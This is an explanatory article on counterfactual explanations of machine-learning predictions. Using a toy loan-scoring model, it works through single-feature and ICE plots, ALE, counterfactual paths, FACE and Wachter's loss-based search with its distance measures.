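# Counterfactual explanations of machine-learning predictions, compared with feature attribution and surrogate models

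## What a counterfactual explanation says, and what other explanations say instead

A counterfactual explanation of a prediction is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to give another output. In the standard example, a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which they wrote with the European Union's data protection law in mind. Much of the later literature starts from their definition.

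Counterfactual explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Other kinds of explanation show how a prediction changes as one input feature changes, give each feature a number for its share in the prediction, or replace the original model with a simpler one. These mostly answer different questions about the same model.

### Models, instances and black boxes

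Here, a model is a function that takes the values of some features, such as a person's income and debts, and returns a number called the score. Comparing the score with a cut-off gives the decision. Martens and Provost note in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* that most classification algorithms work this way, whatever goes on inside them. The instance is the single input whose prediction somebody wants to understand, such as one applicant or one web page.

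People can read some models directly, such as a decision tree with a few branches. Even a small neural network is too complex to read this way. Wachter and colleagues built one to predict law students' grades from three features, and it had 941 weights with only two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Such a model is a black box. The term also covers a model whose owner keeps it secret, so that outsiders can only submit inputs and see outputs. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, say one advantage of counterfactual explanations is that this access is enough to produce them.

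*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes two ways to make a system understandable. A developer can choose a model that people can read, or train an opaque model and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Readable models can predict about as well as opaque ones when the data are well structured and the features meaningful, so choosing one sacrifices less accuracy than people often assume. Most post-hoc methods approximate the model in some way. Their explanations can be global, describing the model over its whole range of inputs, or local, dealing with one instance.

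### A small credit model

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three features. Income I and debt D are in thousands of euros. U is 1 if the applicant has an unpaid bill on file and 0 if not. The score is

score = I − D + 10 × [U = 0 and D ≤ 10]

where the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 40.

Applicant A has an income of 38, a debt of 14 and an unpaid bill. A gets no bonus, scores 38 − 14 = 24, and leaves without a loan. The reference applicant R has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and a clean file, and scores 50 − 8 + 10 = 52. Together with eight others they make up the bank's records:

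| Applicant | I | D | U | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 | refuse |
| 2 | 34 | 12 | 0 | 22 | refuse |
| 3 (A) | 38 | 14 | 1 | 24 | refuse |
| 4 | 42 | 16 | 0 | 26 | refuse |
| 5 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 44 | approve |
| 6 | 46 | 12 | 1 | 34 | refuse |
| 7 (R) | 50 | 8 | 0 | 52 | approve |
| 8 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 55 | approve |
| 9 | 60 | 15 | 0 | 45 | approve |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 1 | 50 | approve |

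Another thousand euros of income adds one point for everybody, but the effect of debt varies. Going from a debt of 10 to a debt of 11 takes away eleven points from a person with a clean file and one point from a person with an unpaid bill. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Someone who has the formula needs no further explanation of the model, but a model this small is useful here because a reader can check any explanation of it by hand.

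### The definition

Wachter and colleagues give counterfactual explanations a fixed form: the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If those variables had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and all the others had stayed the same, the model would have returned p′. The counterfactual is the altered instance, for which the model returns p′.

Applicant A has many counterfactuals. If A's income were 54 and nothing else changed, the score would be 54 − 14 = 40 and the bank would approve. If A instead had a debt of 8 and no unpaid bill, A would get the bonus and the score would be 38 − 8 + 10 = 40. An income of 40, a debt of 10 and no unpaid bill would also give 40. The second counterfactual requires both changes. If A cut the debt to 8 but left the bill unpaid, the score would be 30, and if A cleared the bill but still owed 14, the score would stay at 24.

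For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal counterfactual changes the instance's values as little as possible. They search for it by balancing closeness to the instance against closeness to the desired score. But the smallest change is undefined until someone decides how many thousand euros of income count as much as one unpaid bill. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that the closest counterfactual is always the most useful. A single counterfactual may require changing something the person cannot change, so they often prefer to offer several different ones.

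A counterfactual describes how a decision depends on facts about the applicant. It leaves out the model's internal logic and covers only some of the dependencies. For example, the statement that A needed an income of 54 doesn't mention the debt or the bill, but A would also have passed on the present income with less debt and no bill. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but that a closest counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, which limits its use in showing that a decision was not discriminatory.

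The definition also concerns the model, not the applicant's life. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) treats a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. It distinguishes research on causes, which picks the "if" and estimates the "then", from counterfactual explanation, which fixes the "then" and looks for the "if".

Other definitions are possible. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) start from nine axioms and derive five types of counterfactual. Some types give sufficient reasons, which are new values that are enough to change the outcome, and the others give necessary reasons, which are existing values without which the outcome would have been different. In their toy example, a classifier recommends the beach on every hot day and on no other day, so heat is a necessary reason for every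 beach recommendation. This is a global counterfactual because it concerns a whole class of decisions. They find that nearly all existing methods produce only one of the five types, a local one that gives sufficient new values for a single instance. A's three counterfactuals are all of that type.

### From possible worlds to loan decisions

The idea of a closest alternative comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis discussed the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." Roughly, he held that the sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds where they have no tails and which are otherwise as similar to ours as that allows. Robert Stalnaker had published a similar analysis in 1968, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a statement of the view from 1964.

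Philosophers had noticed that adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. A match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. The same is true of the credit model. If A had an income of 54, A would get the loan, but if A also had a debt of 20, A would score 34 and be refused. The definition therefore has to hold all other variables constant.

It is harder to define what counts as close. W. V. Quine pointed out that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, we could say he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults. Either claim can sound right, depending on what the speaker has in mind. Lewis concluded that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all contemporary accounts agree in some form. A program that searches for the closest counterfactual has no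 such context, so its designer must decide in advance what counts as close.

Martens and Provost brought this form of explanation to machine learning in 2014, for a problem in web advertising. Firms do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so classifiers screen web pages, and somebody then has to justify the decision about a particular page. The vocabulary runs from tens of thousands of words to millions, so nobody can take in a full list of weights. Even a score for each word would not show which combination of words led to the decision. Readable rules extracted from the classifier did not solve the problem either, because they leave some pages unexplained.

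Martens and Provost instead explain a page's classification with a set of words. Deleting all of them changes the classification, but deleting only some of them does not. For one page classified as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Even "welcome" makes sense, because adult sites often open with a greeting and a request to confirm one's age. The sets were typically small, often about a dozen words. Martens and Provost did not intend the method for credit scoring, where regulators often want every possible decision to be justifiable before a model goes into use.

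Three years later Wachter and colleagues made a loan refusal their leading example. They let any variable move in either direction, as income and debt require, whereas deleting words can only lower a variable. They also used the theory of knowledge to support the idea. When a person believes p but would not if q were false, q helps to explain the belief, even if q has no bearing on whether p is true. Their example is somebody who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. On this view, one can explain a model's prediction without knowing anything about causes in the world. They intended these explanations to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

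Verma and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with proposing counterfactual explanations. Shmueli and colleagues credit the 2014 paper, which one of them co-wrote, and describe the later work as a generalisation to tabular data. The second account seems better, since Wachter and colleagues themselves name the document classifier as the closest earlier work in machine learning.

### Four questions about one refusal

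If an explanation answers a question, it helps to know what people ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, worked out which questions the existing methods could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. The resulting list has nine categories of questions. Some concern the training data or the system's accuracy, which applicant A might well care about too. Answering four of the others requires methods that explain the model itself.

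An applicant may want to know what would have to change for the bank to approve the application. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change, and researchers call it recourse when the applicant can bring the change about.

A single-feature curve plots the model's score for one instance as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. It is useful when someone wants to know how changing that feature affects the score, without having a particular decision in mind. The curve is also called a ceteris paribus profile or an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve.

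The usual way to explain a model's score is feature attribution, which gives each feature of the instance a number for its contribution to the score. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the instance, runs the model on them, fits a linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the contributions. SHAP divides credit for the score among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

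The last question is how the bank decides in general. A global surrogate can help answer it. This is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that a developer trains to imitate the complex model over its whole range of inputs. The surrogate's fidelity is how often, or how closely, its output agrees with the complex model's.

| Question | Method | An answer in A's case |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation | An income of 54; or a debt of 8 and no unpaid bill |
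| How does the score move as a feature moves? | Single-feature curve | One point up per thousand euros of income, reaching 40 at an income of 54 |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Feature attribution | A is 28 points below R: 12 come from income, 16 from debt and the bill |
| What simple rule roughly describes the model? | Global surrogate | "Approve from an income of 50": agrees with the model on nine of the ten applicants |

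The pairing of questions and methods follows Liao and Varshney's recommendation to designers, but it is looser than it looks in a table. Liao and colleagues allow that a curve can also show what would have to change, as the income curve does for A. A surrogate can sometimes explain a single decision, but they warn that it may fail to cover a given instance. For example, at Applicant 5's income of 40, the rule in the table would refuse the loan, but the bank approved it.

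Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual answers "why". Verma and colleagues hold that it does not, at least not explicitly. In their example, a bank refuses Alice a mortgage. "Your credit score was too low" tells her why but not what to do, whereas "earn $10,000 more" gives her something to do. Martens and Provost, however, present their sets of words as the reasons a page received its label. Much depends on what one expects of a reason. A's income of 38 is a reason for the refusal in the sense that a high enough income would have reversed it, but the counterfactual does not list everything that counted against A. Such a list, in turn, does not show what each change would achieve. Paying the unpaid bill alone would leave A's score at 24, but because the list attributes a loss of 16 points to the debt and the bill together, A could easily conclude that paying the bill would recover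 some of them.

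## Drawing how a prediction changes along one feature or several

A could check that conclusion by plotting the score against the bill alone, which would give a flat line. Such plots are about the simplest way to examine a model, and they also work on a black box. Because they change only one feature at a time, they miss any counterfactual that needs two changes at once, such as one of A's.

### One applicant, one feature

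For an instance x and a feature j, the single-feature curve is

curve(z) = f(x with feature j set to z)

where f is the model and z runs over the values of the feature.

The textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* starts with a grid of values for the feature, usually evenly spaced between the smallest and largest values in the data. For each grid value, the model makes a prediction for a copy of the instance with the feature set to that value. The plot shows these predictions against the grid values, joined by a line, with a dot marking the instance. If the feature has categories, as the unpaid bill does, the plot uses bars instead. Finding a counterfactual on the plot also requires a horizontal line at the cut-off, which is 40 for the bank.

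| Feature | A's curve | Over the range in the records | Where it reaches 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | I − 14 | from 16 (income 30) to 56 (income 70) | at an income of 54 |
| Debt | 38 − D | from 33 (debt 5) to 18 (debt 20) | never; 38 even with no debt |
| Unpaid bill | 24 | 24 either way | never |

The income curve stays above the cut-off from 54 upwards, so that range is a simple interval counterfactual. A debt of 8 and a settled bill together also bring the score to 40, but somebody who saw only these three curves would conclude that only another 16,000 euros of income would be enough for A.

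The software described in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter from another textbook, uses a grid of 101 points by default, and each point requires one call to the model. A coarse grid requires fewer calls but can hide a jump. For example, on a grid with debts of 5, 10, 15 and 20, the reference applicant R scores 55, 50, 35 and 30. The line through these points falls below 40 at a debt of about 13.3, but R would lose the loan as soon as the debt passed 10.

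*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* also warns against reading the curve as a forecast. If a model predicts the survival of lung-cancer patients from their treatment, the curve for the treatment shows how the prediction would change, and only a causal model could show how survival would. (Causal dependence plots try to narrow this gap by letting other features respond to the change.)

### Many applicants and their average

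An analyst who wants to understand the whole model can draw the same curve for every record. *midr* (2025) reserves "ceteris paribus curve" for a single line and "ICE plot" for a picture with many of them, though other writers use the names more loosely. ICE plots come from Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, who wanted to improve on the partial dependence plot. That older plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows only the average of the curves:

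average curve(z) = (1/n) × the sum, over all n records, of f(record with feature j set to z)

The average curve for income over the bank's ten applicants is I − 7.8, which crosses the cut-off at 47.8. The other applicants owe less than A on average, and four of the ten get the bonus. If A followed this curve and raised their income to 48, their score would be 34 and the bank would refuse them again.

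The average debt curve is worse. It equals 46.5 − D, plus 7 if the debt is at most 10, so it lies above the cut-off for every debt up to 10, but applicant A scores 28 with a debt of 10. The 7-point drop doesn't match any applicant's either, because when debt rises past 10, the seven applicants with clean files lose 10 points each and the other three lose none.

In some models, the average curve hides a feature's effect altogether. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which a feature raises the outcome for about half of the cases and lowers it equally for the rest. The average curve was nearly flat, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell. They found a similar pattern in data on 156 patients from a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment made no difference to the predicted symptom score on average, but it moved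 individual patients' predictions by up to 3 points in either direction, which the researchers regard as clinically significant. The model generally favoured therapy for married patients and the drug for unmarried ones.

When the curves start at very different heights, it's hard to compare their shapes. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its own value at a common reference point, often the smallest value of the feature. The credit model's ten income curves collapse into a single line, because income has the same effect on everyone. If the debt curves are centred at a debt of 5, they split into two groups. At a debt of 20, applicants with an unpaid bill are down 15 points and those with a clean file are down 25. A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead. For the debt curves, the slope is −1 everywhere except for a sharp downward spike just past a debt of 10, which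 appears only for clean files. Goldstein and colleagues also colour the curves by a second feature, and colouring the debt curves by the unpaid bill would make the interaction easy to see.

Such differences in shape show that the fitted model contains an interaction, but the model may have picked up noise rather than an interaction in the process behind the data. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues propose a line-up, in which they simulate 19 datasets without the interaction, refit the model to each, and see whether a viewer can pick out the real plot among the 20. The real plot stood out clearly in the depression data but was much harder to spot in data on white wines.

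### Two features at once

Two features can share a plot, in which case the curve becomes a surface. For A's debt and bill, a few values are enough to see the shape:

| Debt | Score, bill unpaid | Score, bill settled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 43 |
| 8 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 28 | 38 |
| 11 | 27 | 27 |
| 14 (A's debt) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 18 | 18 |

A gets the loan in every cell of the right-hand column where the debt is 8 or less. The single-feature curves cover only the left-hand column and the row for a debt of 14, so they include none of those cells.

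Surfaces soon become impractical for finding counterfactuals as features are added. The number of pairs to plot grows from 3 for a model with 3 features to 190 for a model with 20. Even a complete set of surfaces would miss A's third counterfactual, an income of 40 with a debt of 10 and no unpaid bill, because each surface varies only two features and the score stays below 40 if any of the three changes is left out.

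### Where the grid leaves the data

All of these plots use predictions for people who may not exist. In the bank's records, nobody with an unpaid bill owes less than 12, so A's debt curve below 12 describes a kind of applicant missing from those records. That does no harm here because the formula is known. But a model learned from data has no training examples in such a region, so its predictions there can be almost arbitrary.

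The problem is greatest when features are strongly correlated. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the example of a model of apartment prices, where varying only the floor area produces tiny flats with many rooms. In *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), the model estimates the composition of an atmosphere from its spectrum. A very high reading at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 would also be high. A curve that raises only the 4.3 reading therefore consists largely of physically impossible spectra. Choosing the grid differently doesn't help much. The lecture slides *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE) Plot* compare evenly spaced values, random values and quantiles of the data, all of which can produce unrealistic points.

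Marking each record's actual value on its curve can reveal the problem. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on simulated data with one quadrant left empty. The curves rose steeply through the empty quadrant, where none of them had a marked point. In their wine data, the predicted quality of low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased, but no low-alcohol wine had a pH in the range where the prediction rose. The model probably carried this rise over from stronger wines.

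Marks are less reliable when several features matter together. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* gives the example of a penguin whose altered bill depth looks normal for its body mass and for its species, but not for both at once. An outlier detector can check all the features jointly. *P²CE* (2026) checks counterfactuals with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after only a few splits. An analyst could run the same check on the grid points used to draw a curve, then draw the doubtful part as a dotted line or leave it out.

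Apley (2016) proposed a more thorough remedy for the average curve, accumulated local effects (ALE), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The method divides the range of the feature into intervals. For each interval, it takes only the records that fall there, moves each from the lower end to the upper end, and averages the changes in the score. No record moves further than the width of its interval. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve, which is usually shifted so that its mean is zero.

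With intervals from 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and 15 to 20, the debt curve for the bank's applicants comes out as follows:

| Debt | A's own curve | Average curve | ALE, counted from a debt of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 48.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 28 | 43.5 | −5 |
| 15 | 23 | 31.5 | −15 |
| 20 | 18 | 26.5 | −20 |

As debt rises from 10 to 15, the average curve falls by 12 and the ALE curve falls by 10. Calculating the average curve involves moving all ten applicants' debts across the threshold, including that of Applicant 1, who owes 5. ALE uses only the four applicants whose debts lie in that interval, and only two of them have a bonus they could lose.

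ALE compares each person with a slightly altered copy of the same person, so differences in income cancel out. Those differences can distort the result if we instead average the scores of the real, unaltered people at each level of debt. In the bank's records those averages are 46.5, 31.25 and 38 for the three intervals, as if a very large debt were better than a moderate one. The average rises in the last interval because Applicant 10 owes 20 but earns 70.

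Apley tested the methods on 200 simulated cases with two strongly correlated features, one with a linear effect on the outcome and the other with a quadratic effect. For a regression tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves followed the true effects closely, while the partial dependence curves were far off at low values, where they relied on predictions in a corner of the feature space with no data. When Apley repeated the test with 50 neural networks, ALE was close to the truth every time and partial dependence was often useless. ALE also needs only two model calls per record, however fine the intervals, whereas partial dependence with a 50-point grid needs 50.

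ALE is now a common tool; *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses it with 20 intervals to show how each predictor affects the estimated risk. But it does little for A, because an ALE curve is still an average. Between debts of 10 and 15, A's own score falls by 5, while the ALE curve falls by 10. Apley advises against reading any single-feature effect on its own when features interact strongly. Anyone who wants an individual curve has to use only the part that the data support.

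### The order of the changes

Since A's cheaper-looking route needs two changes, it helps to follow the score from one to the next. A path is an ordered series of feature changes that leads from the instance to a counterfactual. A can take two paths to a debt of 8 and no unpaid bill:

| Order | Scores along the way | Gain from the debt | Gain from the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the bill, then cut the debt | 24, 24, 40 | 16 | 0 |
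| Cut the debt, then settle the bill | 24, 30, 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Average of both orders | | 11 | 5 |

The bill's contribution is undefined until somebody fixes the order of the changes or averages over orders. The total gain is 16 points in either order. The debt is worth 6 points by itself, and the bonus of 10 is credited to whichever change comes last, so averaging gives each change half of it.

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, turn both ideas into charts. They start from a finished counterfactual and measure how much each of its changes adds to the score. Their greedy method tries every remaining change, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats. For A, it cuts the debt first and credits 6 points to the debt and 10 to the bill. CounterShapley averages each change's contribution over all possible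 orders, so its results are Shapley values for the changes. It credits 11 points to the debt and 5 to the bill. The two methods therefore disagree about which change matters more, and they give the same results only when the features don't interact.

The greedy chart shows the score rising step by step past the cut-off. The CounterShapley chart is a single bar, which for A would be 69 per cent debt and 31 per cent bill. In one of Meulemeester and colleagues' examples, a loan applicant would need to be older, earn more, live in another state and be a woman. Salary makes the largest step on the greedy chart, but only because the changes of sex and state come before it. When the effects are averaged over every order of making the changes, salary accounts for 23.2 per cent of the gain and sex for 40.6 per cent. Knowing how much sex contributes doesn't help the applicant, but an auditor would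 want to know it.

Their constellation chart has a dot for every combination of changes, placed at the resulting score. A's chart would have dots at 24 and 30 for the single changes and one at 40 for the pair. It is the only one of the three charts that shows A that neither change works alone. It also shows when a counterfactual includes an unnecessary change, because a smaller combination would already be past the cut-off. But the number of combinations doubles with each added change. Ten changes give 1,024 combinations, while the greedy method needs only 55 trials.

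Other programs search for the counterfactual and the path to it together. In *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026), a learning agent changes one feature at a time and checks after each step whether the predicted class has changed. In a small example, it raises two features without changing the class, then lowers a third, which changes it. A person who completes only part of such a path stays in the original class.

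Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths*, use "path" in a different sense. Their method, CPATH, picks a random sequence of features and shuffles the values of each in turn across the whole dataset, so that one person gets another's income, then another's debt, and so on. When enough predictions have changed class, it stops and stores the sequence. Features that often appear in short successful sequences count as important. For a model that predicts diabetes, shuffling glucose first changed more than 20 per cent of the predictions, while the sequence of family history, glucose, body mass and age changed more than 40 per cent. This gives some information about which features the model uses in combination but no advice to a single patient, although Pfeifer and colleagues suggest generating candidate paths for an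 individual from the stored sequences. Shuffling can also create unrealistic people, and with correlated features CPATH identified the important ones slightly less well than SHAP.

### Routes through the data

A path may pass through situations that hardly anyone is ever in. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary. Other people earn that much, but the applicant may have no realistic way to do so without first gaining skills. *FACE* therefore looks for a counterfactual that the applicant can reach through a series of cases resembling real ones, even if another counterfactual is closer in a straight line.

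Their algorithm, FACE, treats the records as points on a map and connects those that are close together. Each connection has a cost:

cost = distance between the two records × w(density of the data halfway between them)

In the experiments, w is the negative logarithm, so a step through a sparse region has more weight than an equally long step through a dense one. With densities of 0.01 and 0.5, for instance, the sparse step would have nearly seven times the weight. The user can forbid moves such as becoming younger, and can require the destination to have a minimum score and lie in a dense area. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to any qualifying record.

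Ten applicants are too few to estimate a density, but they can illustrate the rest of FACE. Here the distance between two applicants is the difference in income plus the difference in debt, and people can settle bills but not acquire new ones. If no step may be longer than 9, A can reach only Applicants 2 and 4, whom the bank also refused, so FACE finds no counterfactual. With a limit of 10, A can step directly to Applicant 5, who has an income of 40, a debt of 6 and a clean file. Matching Applicant 5 takes more change than necessary, since A could get the loan with the present income and a debt of 8, but it gives A the example of a real applicant who got the loan.

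The result depends on FACE's settings. Poyiadzi and colleagues started with strict settings and relaxed them until a counterfactual appeared. When they relaxed them further on simulated data, some of the counterfactuals were bad. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a common implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so the researchers ran it on a sample. FACE also measures density only at the midpoint of each connection. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) instead builds a route step by step towards a known counterfactual and samples the density along each line. It can require the density to be high enough at every point on the line, or only on average.

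There may be several good routes to an outcome, and people's circumstances change along the way. In *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025) compare whole paths. To compare paths of different lengths, they divide each into the same number of equal parts. Adding up the distances between two paths at each stage shows whether the paths head in the same direction. The branching point is where the distance first exceeds a chosen threshold. A full-time job and a university course may each eventually lead to a loan, but starting one can rule out the other. Late branching is often an advantage because it lets a person put off the choice.

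A has such a choice. Suppose A cuts the debt to 10 and settles the bill, which raises the score to 38. Paying off another 2,000 euros or earning another 2,000 would then bring it to 40. If A instead aims for an income of 54 but only reaches 50, the score is 36, and hardly any of the effort has gone into reducing the debt or clearing the file.

Sokol and colleagues measure this using opportunity potential, the share of the way to one counterfactual that also brings the person closer to another. For straight paths it is (a · b) / (a · a), kept between 0 and 1, where a and b list the changes that lead to the two counterfactuals. Going from A to an income of 54 means the changes (16, 0, 0), and going to a debt of 8 with no bill means (0, −6, −1). Their dot product is zero, so progress towards one is no progress towards the other. The path to a debt of 8 with no bill has a potential of 25/37,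 or about 0.68, for the third counterfactual, which needs the changes (2, −4, −1). As with any distance, the figure depends on the units, which here treat settling a bill as equal to a change of a thousand euros.

Their program, FACELIFT, extends FACE by taking the nearest few counterfactuals and choosing the one with the highest opportunity potential. On a German credit dataset, choosing among five raised the potential to 0.61, compared with 0.31 for FACE and 0.32 for Prototype, the method that found the closest counterfactuals. This gain is expected because FACELIFT selects for opportunity potential, so the distance to its counterfactuals is more informative. That distance averaged 2.40, slightly more than FACE's 2.16 but over twice Prototype's 1.14. Sokol and colleagues describe the extra distance as small, which is true only in comparison with FACE.

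## Searching for the smallest change that alters the outcome

A's three counterfactuals came from working through the bank's formula by hand. With a black box, a program has to search for counterfactuals. It needs a measure of the size of a change and a procedure for searching the possible changes, and methods differ in both.

### Wachter's loss

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. The program looks for the altered instance x′ that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

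loss = λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the instance, y′ is the desired score, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term is large when the score is far from y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. λ (lambda) sets how much missing the desired score counts relative to distance from x.

To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

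d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Each feature's change is divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the records' distances from their own median. In the bank's records, the median income is 44,000 euros with a MAD of 8,000, and the median debt is 12,000 euros with a MAD of 3,500. A change of 8,000 euros in income therefore counts as much as a change of 3,500 euros in debt. The same change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people, and a few extreme records hardly affect the MAD. Adding up absolute changes rather than their squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

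The unpaid bill breaks the formula. Seven of the ten applicants have no unpaid bill, so both the median and the MAD are 0, and the program would have to divide by zero. The same happens with any yes-or-no feature on which more than half of the records agree. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count any change of category as a distance of 1. With that rule for the bill, A's counterfactuals compare as follows:

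| Counterfactual | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income 54 | 16/8 | 2.00 |
| Income 40, debt 10, bill settled | 2/8 + 4/3.5 + 1 | 2.39 |
| Debt 8, bill settled | 6/3.5 + 1 | 2.71 |

No other change gets A the loan at a distance below 2.00, so an income of 54 is the nearest counterfactual. If A's income cannot change, the only counterfactual left in the table is a debt of 8 with the bill settled.

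### Raising λ

The search for a counterfactual uses the same optimization methods as neural network training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. The program starts from random values for x′ and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the loss. When the values settle, it compares the score with the target. If the gap is still too large, it raises λ and continues.

We can work this out by hand for A, at least when only income changes. If income rises by t, the loss is λ(16 − t)² + t/8. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best t falls short of 16 by 1/(16λ). If λ is below about 0.004, the loss is lowest with no change in income.

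| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 38 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 47.75 | 33.75 |
| 0.1 | 53.38 | 39.38 |
| 1 | 53.94 | 39.94 |

The score gets ever closer to 40 without reaching it, and the bank refuses anyone with a score of 39.94. Wachter and colleagues stop when the score is close enough. In their diabetes example, they aim for a risk score of 0.5 and report counterfactuals with 0.51. Such a gap is harmless for a risk score, but a loan decision has a hard cut-off, so the target should be slightly above it. With a target of 41 and a λ of 1, A's score would be 40.94 and the counterfactual would be valid, although it would require about 940 euros more income than necessary. Mothilal and colleagues instead replace the first term with a hinge loss, which stops penalising the score once it is past the cut-off by a set margin, so moving it further does not reduce the loss.

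The program can also get stuck at a result that isn't the best. At A's position, the slopes reflect the benefit of more income and less debt, but not the bonus. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. For A, some starting points would have a small debt and a clean file, where the bonus already applies. The results of the other runs can serve as alternative explanations.

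Yes-or-no features are also a problem because the program treats them as ordinary numbers. In the law student data, where race is coded as 0 or 1, it returned values such as 0.9 and −0.3. The remedy was to run the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and take the closer result. For A, the run with the bill unpaid would give a distance of 2.00, and the run with it settled would give 2.39. The number of runs doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature.

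This search needs the model's gradients, which are the slopes of its score with respect to each feature. Anyone with full access to a neural network can calculate them, but a tree ensemble's score changes in steps and has no useful slopes. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) note in *NICE* that tree ensembles are often among the best models for tabular data. A program with only black-box access can estimate gradients by calling the model many times, but they regard this as a computational bottleneck. Such access is therefore a poor fit for this search, though it is enough for some other methods.

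### Nearest by which measure

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances when searching for changes that would give each of the law students an average predicted grade. For a student with a previous grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, plain squared differences gave a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade-point averages, so a realistic change in the exam score counted as a very large distance. Scaling the squared differences by each feature's spread gave 2.9 and 34.1. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

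Another measure, the Gower distance, divides each numerical change by the feature's range in the data, counts a change of category as 1, and averages over the features. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) uses it alongside a count of the features changed. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) measures how many percentiles a person would have to move within the population, and one of its cost functions is the largest such move in any single feature. Among the ten applicants, A's income is at the 30th percentile and an income of 54 would be at the 70th, a move of 40 percentiles.

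| Measure | Income 54 | Debt 8, bill settled | Income 40, debt 10, bill settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes divided by the MAD | 2.00 | 2.71 | 2.39 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 256 | 37 | 21 |
| Gower distance | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest percentile shift | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Raising income alone is the nearest counterfactual on three of these measures, and changing all three features is the nearest on the other two. Cutting the debt to 8 and settling the bill is not the nearest on any of them, though A might find it much easier than earning another 16,000 euros a year.

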